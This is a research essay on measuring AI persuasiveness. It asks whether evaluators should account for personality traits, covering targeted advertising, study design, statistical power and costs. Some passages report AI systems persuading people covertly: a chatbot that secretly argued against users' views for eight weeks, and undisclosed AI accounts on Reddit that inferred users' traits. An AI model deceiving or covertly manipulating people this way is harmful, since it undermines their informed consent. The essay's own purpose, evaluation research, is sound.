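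Participants in every group also began by telling the chatbot what worried them about genetically modified food. Even without a profile, the chatbot could therefore respond to each person's main concern, which may be why the profiles added so little.

### Should evaluators give the AI a personality profile?

The evidence doesn't justify accounting for personality in a routine comparison of models. The most precise estimate is that personal information makes a conversation about half a point more persuasive, and none of these experiments shows that personality traits would add more. An evaluation team with time to improve only one thing should work on the prompt.

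False reassurance from a test of how persuasive a model can be at most could be harmful, and the experiments don't provide the evidence such a test would need. Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues tailored messages to personality traits but measured ratings or willingness to pay. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions in conversations but supplied the AI with attitudes and demographics, not personality traits. None of the experiments gave an AI a participant's personality profile for a persuasive conversation and compared the change in opinion with that from the best untailored conversation.

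Another limitation is that most of the work used GPT-4 or older models, and the one study with GPT-5 varied the chatbot's personality but didn't tell it the participant's. Matz and colleagues had planned to use several traits at once, but ChatGPT wrote a separate sentence for each trait instead of a coherent message for the whole person. A newer model may do this much better, so weak results from 2023 are a poor guide to what it could do with a full profile.

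Tests of a model's maximum persuasiveness should therefore include an extra condition in which the model receives a personality profile of the person it is trying to persuade, at least until a few such tests show that the profile adds nothing. Evaluators should put as much work into the untailored prompt as into the tailored one, because a weak generic prompt could make the profile look valuable. They should also tell the model that it may ignore the profile, because forced tailoring could hide the profile's value.

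They should also try information that these experiments left out. None of them tailored messages to need for cognition, the trait with the clearest role in the ELM, or trained a model on conversations labelled with participants' personality traits. Past conversations may also be more useful than a questionnaire, because a chatbot with a year of someone's conversations in its memory has a record of which arguments that person accepted and rejected. None of these experiments gave an AI anything like that record.

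## From paid online conversations to ordinary life

Most of the psychology behind the case for measuring traits comes from university laboratories. In the classic experiments on the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), undergraduates listened to a recording about exams or looked at advertisements, with little else to do. AI evaluations use a wider range of adults but pay them to sit through a conversation. Outside a study, people can ignore an attempt to persuade them. A trait could therefore matter less in ordinary life, because few people give a message enough attention for the trait to make a difference. It could also matter more, because it may affect who gives the message any attention.

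### Facebook advertisements matched to personality

The best-known field evidence on personality comes from advertising. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. They tested whether matching a message to personality works on people who are just browsing, because most earlier studies had been small and done in laboratories.

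Facebook let advertisers target people who had "liked" a particular page, but not people with a particular personality. The researchers had a database of Facebook users who had taken a 100-item personality test. They worked out the average personality of the people who liked each page and chose pages with extreme averages. Liking "Stargate" or "Computers" suggested introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" suggested extraversion. The researchers therefore inferred the personality of each person who saw the advertisements from a single Like, not from a test.

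The first campaign promoted a beauty retailer to women for a week, with some advertisements written for introverts and others for extraverts. The second promoted a crossword app with advertisements written for people high or low in openness. In both campaigns, each audience saw either matched or mismatched advertisements. The table shows purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published totals.

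| Audience and outcome | Matching advertisement | Mismatching advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts, beauty purchases | 16 | 8 |
| Extraverts, beauty purchases | 14 | 11 |
| Low openness, app installations | 956 | 415 |
| High openness, app installations | 478 | 537 |

Compared with mismatched advertisements, matched ones raised the odds of a beauty purchase by 54% and of an app installation by 31%, averaged over the two audiences. A fairer comparison is with sending everyone the advertisement that worked best overall. For the beauty retailer, that was the introverts' version. If the audiences were the same size, it would have produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000, and matching would have produced 15.1, an improvement of 11%. For the crossword app, the version for people low in openness did at least as well as the other version in both audiences, so matching would have added nothing.

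The results also depend on which outcome is measured. In the beauty campaign, matching had no effect on clicks, but about 4.6% of clicks on matching advertisements led to a purchase, compared with 3.0% of clicks on mismatching ones. In the crossword campaign, matching raised clicks in both audiences but raised installations only among people low in openness. An advertiser who measured only clicks would have missed the effect on beauty purchases and concluded that matching worked on both crossword audiences.

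The third campaign targeted an audience that a games company had already chosen: people connected with games such as Farmville, whose Likes suggested that they were introverted. An advertisement offering a puzzle "to wind down with" after a hard day had 30% higher odds of being clicked and 15% higher odds of leading to an installation than the company's usual advertisement, which promised "intense action". Extraverts might have preferred the gentler advertisement too, but the researchers report additional evidence that its general appeal doesn't explain the whole effect.

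None of the campaigns included a comparison group that saw no advertisement, so they don't show how much the advertisements persuaded anyone. They also measured very rare actions. The beauty campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people.

### Who saw which advertisement

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. The study's researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected which people within an audience saw each advertisement, and it is designed to select those most likely to respond. For example, the software might have shown the extraverts' advertisement mostly to younger women and the introverts' advertisement mostly to older women. If the older women bought more cosmetics regardless of the wording, the introverts' advertisement would still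 look more persuasive.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that these algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but thought the algorithms were unlikely to explain their own results. The beauty campaign gives them some support, because each audience bought more after seeing the matching advertisement. If Facebook had simply found keener shoppers for one advertisement, that advertisement would have done better with both audiences. To produce the observed pattern, the software would have had to find keener shoppers for the introverts' advertisement among introverts and for the extraverts' advertisement among extraverts. Software that learns who responds to what could do this, but it might have used a characteristic other than personality. The result held when the researchers adjusted for age.

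The crossword campaign is harder to defend. Within the audience low in openness, Facebook showed the matching advertisement to 18,210 people and the mismatching one to 8,926. An even random split would have produced groups of nearly the same size, so something other than chance evidently affected who saw which advertisement. Differences in budget or price could explain the imbalance without making the groups different in any other way.

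Later work has strengthened the general objection. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes research demonstrating the problem in a real advertising test. The researchers advise marketers to keep using these tests to predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform, but not to treat the results as evidence about the advertisements' content. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* had the same problem, as its analyses suggested that Meta had not distributed the advertisements at random. One solution, described in *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, is to assign whole geographical districts to different advertisements, so that the software doesn't determine which advertisement each person in a district could see.

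Another group of critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the results counted against psychological targeting, but Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *Reply to Sharp et al*. The campaigns are reasonable evidence that an advertiser could sell more by matching advertisements to an audience's Likes, but weaker evidence that personality caused the difference. This is partly because people who like "Stargate" differ from people who like "Making People Laugh" in their interests as well as their extraversion.

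### How a paid conversation differs from ordinary exposure

Someone scrolling past a cosmetics advertisement may look at it for only a second, while a participant in an AI evaluation spends several minutes reading and replying. The table lists the main differences between a paid conversation and ordinary life, and what the ELM implies for each.

| | Paid conversation | Ordinary life | What the ELM implies for ordinary life |
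|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The task requires reading and replying | People can skim or leave | Cues matter more, and so does need for cognition |
| Choice to take part | Payment attracts people with little interest in the topic | People mostly discuss what concerns them | Those who talk think harder, sometimes to defend their view |
| Awareness of persuasion | Often easy to guess | The persuader can hide it | Less scrutiny, unless people become suspicious |
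| Repetition | Usually one conversation | Possibly dozens | More chances to examine the arguments, until people get bored |
| Competing messages | Usually none | Opponents reply | Changes based on careful thought survive better |
| Outcome | Usually a rating | A vote, purchase or donation | Thoughtful attitudes predict actions better |
| Delay | Usually minutes | Weeks or months | People who thought more keep more of the change |

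Attention matters most for the question of personality. If a paid task makes nearly everyone read carefully, people who enjoy thinking lose much of what distinguishes them from others. Let $q_H$ and $q_L$ be the shares of people high and low in need for cognition who would think carefully about a message without being paid. Suppose the paid task makes a fraction $c$ of the others do so too. The difference between the two groups in careful thinking is then

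$$(1 - c)(q_H - q_L)$$

Suppose 60% of people who score high on need for cognition and 20% of those who score low would think carefully without being prompted, and that an AI moves careful thinkers by 10 points and everyone else by 4. In ordinary life, the AI would move high scorers by 7.6 points and low scorers by 5.2. If the paid task made three-quarters of the remaining people in each group think carefully too, the effects would be 9.4 and 8.8. The evaluation would overstate the average effect and shrink the gap between the groups from 2.4 points to 0.6. A team could then correctly report that need for cognition hardly mattered in its experiment, even though it mattered a good deal in ordinary life.

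These numbers are invented, and the difference could go the other way. Participants who do many studies for money may skim whatever they can, while someone who asks a chatbot whether to remortgage their house will probably read every word. According to the ELM, need for cognition matters least when people already have a strong reason to think, and many ordinary conversations with chatbots are about the user's own problems. The example fits unsolicited political messages better.

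Experiments on making people aware of an AI's intent to persuade have had mixed results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot introduced as outreach from a campaign promoting that policy. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive, even though participants could have inferred this intent from the introduction. This agrees with the result for the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect when it argued against conspiracy theories they believed.

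These results may not conflict. In *Just the Facts*, the AI reduced belief by about 11 points without the announcement, and the announcement shrank that effect by an estimated 1.8 points. The researchers' statistical test favoured no difference, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. Orchinik and Rand's warning roughly halved persuasion. The same reduction here would be a loss of about 5.3 points, which is inside that interval. The wording may also matter, because being told that an AI will try to persuade you is less alarming than being told that someone may have set it up to manipulate you.

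### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

If awareness of a persuasion attempt were the main obstacle, a chatbot that hid its purpose should be especially persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified version of the chatbot. A third used the unmodified version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

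The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation.

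Both results are credible because participants were randomly assigned. The first is the effect of giving someone the modified chatbot for eight weeks, including days when they didn't mention economic policy. The second is the effect of a conversation in which the chatbot could argue its case throughout. The tenfold difference between them can't be attributed to secrecy alone, because the open conversation also involved more concentrated argument and more attention to the policy, and it came at the end, which left less time for its effect to fade.

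The meaning of the average effect depends on how often the topic came up. If only one user in ten ever raised it, an average effect of 0.034 would mean an effect of 0.34 among the people who heard the arguments, almost as large as that of the open conversation. If everyone raised it every week, hidden persuasion would be weak. A government worried about a chatbot that waits for users to raise a topic could be reassured in both cases, but a laboratory that wants to know how persuasive a model can be would draw opposite conclusions from them.

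The headline effects are averages, so they don't show whether personality mattered. The stealth experiment is also poorly suited to testing this. With three groups of about equal size, chance alone would typically shift the estimated effect by 0.03 or 0.04 standard deviations, as much as the effect itself. The experiment could reliably detect a difference in persuasion between people high and low in a trait only if that difference were several times larger than the average effect.

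Personality could still have affected how much persuasion people received. The chatbot argued only when the user brought up the topic, and people who enjoy discussing ideas may do that more often. If people with a high need for cognition raised economic policy in five conversations and those with a low need raised it in one, the first group would have heard far more of the chatbot's arguments. Access to the chatbot would then affect the two groups differently, even if each argument worked equally well on everyone. To separate how much persuasion people receive from how strongly they respond to it, researchers could record how often each person raised the topic and randomly vary how often the chatbot introduces it.

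A telephone experiment is closer to how campaigns contact people. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, an AI called about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, but the outcome depended on the topic and on characteristics of the participants. Those characteristics could be party or starting opinion as easily as extraversion, so the result justifies looking for differences between people but gives no reason to expect that personality explains them.

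Ethical limits help explain why there are so few experiments of this kind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. Moderators and users objected that nobody had consented, Reddit banned the accounts, and the original paper disappeared from public view. The experiment would have been the most realistic test of tailoring by an AI, although its subjects had still chosen a forum devoted to argument.

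### Attitudes and actions

A campaign usually wants people to do something, and the people whose opinions change most may not be the ones who act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested this with 14,779 people in the UK. An AI talked to them about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

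The AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, those that changed attitudes to the petition more did not tend to produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second study, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

With only 15 conditions, a result of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation hard to see. Stronger evidence comes from the prompt telling the model to supply information about the issue, which was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

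The most important subgroup result is that the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but raised signing mainly among people who did. The researchers checked that supporters' smaller change in attitude was not just because they had no room left on the scale. So the group most susceptible in an evaluation of attitudes may be the least susceptible in an evaluation of actions. The same could happen with personality. Conscientious people, for example, might be slow to change their minds but quick to act on a view they already hold. Evaluators would therefore need to test whether a trait's effect on ratings predicts its effect on votes before relying on it.

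The information prompt's poor result with signatures doesn't refute the ELM. According to the theory, attitudes based on more thought should predict behaviour better, so one might expect the prompt to do well on both outcomes. But this prediction concerns whether people act on their new attitudes later, after the AI's encouragement has ended, and participants decided whether to sign within minutes. A supporter may also sign because the AI asked at the right moment, without any change of attitude.

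### How much do the model, format and topic explain?

If setting, outcome and topic matter this much, they might explain most of the disagreement between studies and leave little for personality to explain. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems at first to support this. It pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI and humans were almost equally persuasive, but the results varied between studies, and an estimated 76% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce.

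The researchers then tested three explanations: which model the study used, whether it used a conversation or a single message, and whether the topic was politics, health or something else. None of these made a statistically significant difference by itself. Together, they explained 82% of the variation between studies that remained after allowing for chance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, takes this to mean that most of the variation was due to these three features.

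The data can't support so strong a conclusion. The combined analysis used 12 results to estimate an intercept and five other coefficients. In an ordinary regression, five columns of random numbers would on average explain 5/11, or 45%, of the variation among 12 points. The statistic in a meta-analysis is somewhat different, but the danger is the same, and Hölbling and colleagues warn about it. After adjustment for format and topic, the analysis found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive, relative to humans, than GPT-4 and its variants. This result looks especially doubtful. The analysis probably could not separate the effects of the models from those of the studies that used them.

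The 82% also doesn't measure differences between people. The studies measured how much more persuasive AI was than humans, and a group that is equally easy for both to persuade has no effect on that difference. Even if format explained every difference between the studies' averages, individuals within each study could still vary widely. Because every study recruited participants through an online panel, the analysis can't compare panels with ordinary life.

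Experiments that randomly vary one feature give better answers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues found little benefit from conversation, so the advantage may depend on the model, the topic or what the AI says. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. These experiments show that model and format can matter a great deal in a paid study. To compare their effects with that of personality, researchers would need to vary model, format and topic in one experiment and measure participants' traits.

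### Who agrees to talk

AI chatbots can affect an election this way only if people respond to them. David Rand, one of the researchers behind a large study of AI conversations with voters, calls this a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people (less than 1%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

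Real campaigns have also had trouble getting people into long conversations with AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of American campaigns used AI to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted.

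Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertisements in those elections and did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about persuasive conversations, because AI can make an advertisement cheaper without making it more convincing, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The reply rate is more informative, though one campaign's experience may not be typical.

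AI persuasion can still be useful to a campaign when few people participate, because sending another message costs little. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is one of several bottlenecks, but also cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, a campaign would care a lot about anything that predicted who would reply.

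Personality might do that, and it would then matter in the field even if it had no effect on a completed conversation. Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the people a campaign approaches, $e_g$ the fraction of the group who talk to the chatbot, and $\tau_g$ the effect on those who do. If the chatbot has no effect on anyone else, the average effect across everyone approached is

$$\sum_g w_g\, e_g\, \tau_g$$

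Suppose a campaign messages people to start conversations, and 3% of extraverts reply but only 1% of introverts. If a conversation moves both groups by 10 points, the average effect per message is 0.3 points for extraverts and 0.1 for introverts. A standard evaluation would correctly show that a conversation has the same effect on both groups. But if half the people on the campaign's list were extraverts, messaging only them would raise the average effect per message from 0.2 points to 0.3.

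Selection can also change which model does best. In the earlier example, model A was better for people high in need for cognition and model B for people low in it, and A did better overall whenever more than a third of people were high scorers. If half the national population are high scorers, A leads by 2 points. But if high scorers are only a third as likely to reply to a campaign's chatbot, they make up a quarter of the people who talk to it. Among those people, A moves opinions by 9.5 points and B by 10.5. Testing on a panel that perfectly matched the national population, or was reweighted to match it, would therefore favor the wrong model for this use.

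The people who reply may also be unusually easy or hard to persuade. Tadepalli suspects that people who agree to take part in studies don't hold their views very strongly. If the same is true of people who reply to a campaign, a paid study could describe them quite well but overstate how much people would be persuaded if everyone took part. But payment and curiosity may attract different people. Someone who talks to a chatbot for £12 an hour might never answer a text from a politician, and someone who does answer may want to argue.

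Researchers can mostly only guess how personality affects whether people reply. Extraverts may be more willing to chat, and people high in need for cognition may enjoy a debate, but distrust of AI or dislike of politics could easily outweigh both. The campaigns' reply rates are not linked to personality scores. Researchers could collect both cheaply by giving a large panel a personality questionnaire, waiting a few weeks, and then sending a random part of the panel an unpaid invitation to discuss politics with an AI. Offering money to only some of the people invited would also show whether those who take part only when paid respond differently to the conversation.

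## What it costs to measure trait differences, and what it adds

A personality questionnaire adds only a minute or two to an evaluation. The main expense is recruiting enough people to tell whether a trait changes the AI's effect, which usually takes far more participants than measuring the average effect. Whether the larger sample is worth paying for depends on how much accounting for the trait could change a score or a ranking.

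### Why trait differences need large samples

Researchers often plan a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they care about. At the usual 5% significance threshold, this requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

Suppose $N$ people take part, half of them talk to the AI and half are controls, and ratings within each half have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the average effect is

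$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 20 points and the effect is 10 points, $N$ has to be (2.8 × 2 × 20 ÷ 10)², or about 125 people.

Now suppose half the participants are high in need for cognition and half are low, and the team wants to know whether the AI moves one group more than the other. It has to estimate the effect in each group and subtract one from the other. This uses four averages, each from a quarter of the participants, so the standard error is $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, twice as large as before. To detect a difference of 2 points, $N$ has to be (2.8 × 4 × 20 ÷ 2)², or about 12,500. That is 100 times as many people, because doubling the standard error multiplies the sample by 4 and detecting an effect a fifth the size multiplies it by 25.

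Gelman (2023) uses the same formulas in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* to derive a rule of thumb. If the difference between two groups is half the size of the average effect, detecting it takes 16 times the sample needed to detect the average effect. For a 10-point average effect and a 5-point difference, that means about 2,000 people. Gelman regards half as a reasonable default, but the multiple depends on how large the difference is relative to the average effect. If the AI moved one group 15 points and the other 5, the multiple would be 4. If it moved one group 20 points and the other not at all, the difference would be as easy to detect as the average effect, because both the difference and its standard error would be twice as large.

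Small studies also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect. A study with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect a difference half that size, and Gelman calculates that statistically significant results will overstate the true difference more than threefold on average.

Evaluators can reduce all these numbers by adjusting for each person's first rating. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the remaining standard deviation is 12 points instead of 20. The required samples then fall from 125 to 45 and from 12,500 to 4,500, so the larger is still 100 times the smaller.

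### Short questionnaires and split scales

The figure of 12,500 assumes that the team knows exactly who is high and who is low in the trait, but questionnaires are less accurate than that. A scale's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. To keep the same power, a team has to divide its sample size by the reliability, so a scale with a reliability of 0.6 needs two-thirds more people, or about 21,000.

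A short scale can be better than that. In *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018) used British and American data to choose the six best items from the standard 18, and found that the short version lost little. In a German sample described in *Need for cognition, academic self-efficacy and parental education*, those six items had a reliability of 0.76 or 0.84, depending on the formula, which raises the required sample by 32% or 19%, respectively. Cutting further is riskier. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues cite unpublished work in which a two-item version missed an effect of need for cognition that longer versions reliably found.

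Splitting a scale in half also wastes data. It treats someone just above the middle as identical to the most thoughtful person in the sample and quite unlike someone just below the middle. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect rises steadily with the trait, detecting the effect takes 12,500 people with the split but only about 8,000 with the full scores.

Noise in the outcome matters too. Simulations in *Nothing wrong about change*, a paper on predicting who benefits from cognitive training, show that more reliable measures can raise statistical power without extra participants. An easy way to do this is to ask three questions about an attitude and average the answers, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

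### False positives

A team that tests need for cognition and the Big Five on ten topics runs 60 tests. Even if no trait mattered, about three would be significant at the 5% level. The true number of tests may be higher, because an analyst who finds nothing can split the sample at a different point or look only at women. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suspects that this kind of searching is the most likely reason so many underpowered studies of interactions seem to succeed.

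The blog also describes the more innocent mistake of concluding that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose an AI moves extraverts by 4 points and introverts by 3, each with a standard error of 1.9. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 1 point with a standard error of 2.7, which is no evidence that the groups differ.

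Replication projects give some reason to be suspicious of interaction findings. Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, cite an analysis in which 8 of 41 interaction findings replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other findings. They argue that low power is only part of the explanation, and that an interaction's plausibility before testing also matters. If researchers ran 1,000 tests on traits picked without much reason, and 100 of those traits really mattered, tests with 10% power and a 5% significance threshold would detect 10 real effects and produce 45 false positives, so fewer than one in five discoveries would be true. If theory had guided the choice and half the traits mattered, two-thirds of the discoveries would be true at the same power. This favours measuring need for cognition over the Big Five, because the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) makes a definite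 prediction about need for cognition and none about the Big Five.

Pre-specification limits the searching. Before collecting data, the team publishes which traits it will test, how it will score them, which outcome it will use and how large a difference would matter. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, which reports a consensus among experts on clinical trials, recommends setting the size of difference that matters in advance, because a null result means little unless the study could have detected a difference that large. An evaluation with 1,000 participants and a standard deviation of 20 can reliably detect only a difference of about 7 points or more between two equal groups. A finding of no significant personality difference would therefore not rule out a difference of 3 points.

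Researchers can also correct for the number of tests. The strictest common method divides the 5% threshold by that number. False-discovery correction is less strict. It is designed to keep the expected share of false findings among the claimed ones below 5%. In the usual version, the analyst ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.05 \times k/m$. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that passes and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. For example, suppose six traits give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.8. The first three thresholds are 0.008, 0.017 and 0.025, and the rest are at most 0.05, so only the first two traits pass. The strict method would accept only the first.

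### How far a trait can distort a score

Suppose a team ignores a trait that divides people into two groups. Its average is then wrong by

$$(\text{panel share} - \text{target share}) \times (\text{difference between the groups' effects})$$

If the effects on high and low scorers differ by 2 points, and high scorers make up 70% of the panel but 50% of the target population, the error is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. So it could take 12,500 people to detect the 2-point difference, even though ignoring it would change a 10-point score by only 4%. *Countering Antivax Misinformation via Social Media* reports that Coppock compared 15 experiments on an online convenience panel with the same experiments on probability samples and found similar effects. This is consistent with most errors from the mix of participants being this small.

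Differences between AI models are often larger. Chen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of leading models in two experiments on Prolific. The first tested four models on 12,988 participants in August 2025. The second tested four models, three of them newer, on 6,157 participants in November. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The control group mostly watched an unrelated video. In the second experiment, the AI always argued against the participant's starting view.

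The table shows results from that second experiment. The first column gives average effects, converted from the five-point agreement scale to a 0–100 scale. The other columns show the share of people who ended up on the AI's side, in percentage points above the control group.

| Model | Average effect, 0–100 scale | Average effect, percentage points | Tuition, people who began opposed | Tuition, people who began in favour |
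|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 18.7 | 31.4 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 22.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 25.2 | 5.2 |
| Grok 4 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 19.1 | 4.9 |

On the 0–100 scale, the best and worst models are about 4 points apart, ten times the 0.4-point error in the example. Claude and GPT-5 are only 0.3 points apart, so the error could hide the difference between them unless it affected every model's score equally.

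Chen and colleagues report no results by personality. They do break down the results by topic and starting view, and starting view mattered more than the choice of model. On tuition, Claude moved 31.4% of opponents and 7.1% of supporters, a gap of 24 points, while the models differed by at most 12 points among opponents. Claude was also well ahead of GPT-5 among opponents and slightly behind it among supporters. Its advantage over GPT-5 differed between the two groups by about 3.6 standard errors on the five-point scale, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the number of pairs one could compare. But the two groups heard opposite arguments, so the reversal may reflect Claude being better at arguing for the tuition policy than against it, rather than a difference in who is persuadable.

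The choice of prompt also changed the order of the top two models. With a plain instruction to persuade, GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people and Claude 17.4%. With an instruction to rely on information, GPT-5 fell to 11.0% and Claude rose to 20.3%. A team that used only one of these prompts would have missed this reversal.

### Reversals are easier to detect than small differences

The arithmetic that makes small trait differences so expensive is kinder to a search for reversals, where one model is ahead in one group and behind in the other. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and model A leads model B by $L_1$ points in the first group and $L_2$ in the second. The average lead is $\bar{L} = (L_1 + L_2)/2$, and the difference between the leads is

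$$L_1 - L_2 = 2(\bar{L} - L_2)$$

If A leads on average but trails in the second group, $L_2$ is negative, so the difference between the groups is more than twice the average lead. The standard error of that difference is exactly twice the standard error of the average lead. A study with 80% power to show that A leads on average therefore has at least 80% power to detect any difference between the groups large enough to put B ahead in one of them. About 350 people would be enough for the two invented models whose ranking reversed between samples.

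The guarantee covers one trait and one pair of models at a time, and it weakens if one group is much smaller than the other. With a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.6, the power to detect a reversal that is only just large enough falls from 80% to about 58%. Many evaluations also lack the power to establish the average lead, so for close rankings, chance is usually a bigger threat than an unmeasured trait. If two models are 1 point apart, showing which is ahead takes about 12,500 people, even without considering personality.

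### Four designs and their prices

At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, a 20-minute session costs about £4 and a one-minute questionnaire about 20p, excluding platform fees and the cost of running the model.

The cheapest option is to record a few traits and publish the data. Evaluators would give everyone the same validated questionnaire before the conversation, then release each person's scores, assigned condition and ratings, with identifying details removed. Six questions on need for cognition and ten on the Big Five might take two minutes. With 5,000 participants, the extra time would add £2,000 to a £20,000 study.

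Researchers can pool evaluations of this kind, so no single one needs enough statistical power. Eight evaluations with 1,600 participants each would together exceed the 12,500 threshold. A study as large as the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with equal arms, could by itself detect a difference of about 0.8 points between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of participants on a trait. Analysts should estimate the trait difference within each evaluation and then average those estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. If they combined all the participants without accounting for which evaluation each came from, an evaluation that tested a strong model on many extraverts would make extraverts look more persuadable. They should also check how much the estimates vary, since opposite results for two models could average out to zero.

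A second option is to reweight the results to match a target population. The team first surveys that population with the same questions to estimate how common each trait is. It then weights each participant by their group's share of the target population divided by the group's share of the panel. If high scorers make up 70% of the panel and 50% of the target population, they get a weight of 0.71 and low scorers get 1.67. Reweighting requires no new conversations, but in this example the result is about as precise as one from an unweighted sample 16% smaller.

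Reweighting sometimes makes little difference. In *How does progressivity impact tax morale?*, an experiment with over 30,000 people in eight developing countries, weighting by age and gender left the effects almost identical. The change was much bigger when Chen and colleagues adjusted an earlier study of a campaign advertisement to match their new sample on ten characteristics, mostly political and demographic. The advertisement's estimated effect fell from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points, although the samples differed only modestly. If the only difference were a 10-point shift in one group's share of the sample, the advertisement's effects on that group and on everyone else would have to differ by 38 points to produce that fall. Shifts in several characteristics together could produce it more easily. But the standard error also halved, and weighting usually makes an estimate less precise,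 so the estimation method may account for part of the change.

Weighting does little to help when a sample has very few people from a group. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, recruited 290 people on Prolific, of whom 265 scored above the midpoint on agreeableness and 25 below it. If a persuasion study split 25 such people between an AI and a control condition, the estimated effect on them would have a standard error of about 8 points, so giving them more weight would mostly amplify noise.

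The third design solves this by recruiting extra people from particular trait groups. The team gives a large panel the questionnaire, invites people with high and low scores, and randomly assigns AI or control within each group. If the effect differs by 2 points between the two halves of a scale and rises steadily with the trait, it should differ by about 3.2 points between the top and bottom quarters. Detecting that difference takes about 5,000 people instead of 12,500. Screening 10,000 people costs £2,000 and the conversations cost £20,000, for a total of £22,000, compared with £50,000 for the larger study.

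Medical researchers do something similar when they recruit trial participants by genotype. In one set of calculations in *Statistical power considerations in genotype-based recall randomized controlled trials*, this cut the sample needed to detect an interaction from about 600 to about 70, with moderate measurement error. A questionnaire score is much less stable than a genotype, and some people get extreme scores by chance, so the team should measure the trait again before the conversation. It also has to reweight the results before reporting a population average, because it left out people with middling scores.

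None of these three designs tests the ELM's main prediction, because the AI chooses its own arguments. The fourth design randomises argument quality. The model writes a large set of arguments, and the researchers pretest them as Petty and colleagues did. They choose a strong set and a weak set, matched for number and length. They then measure participants' need for cognition and randomly assign each person to an AI restricted to one of the sets.

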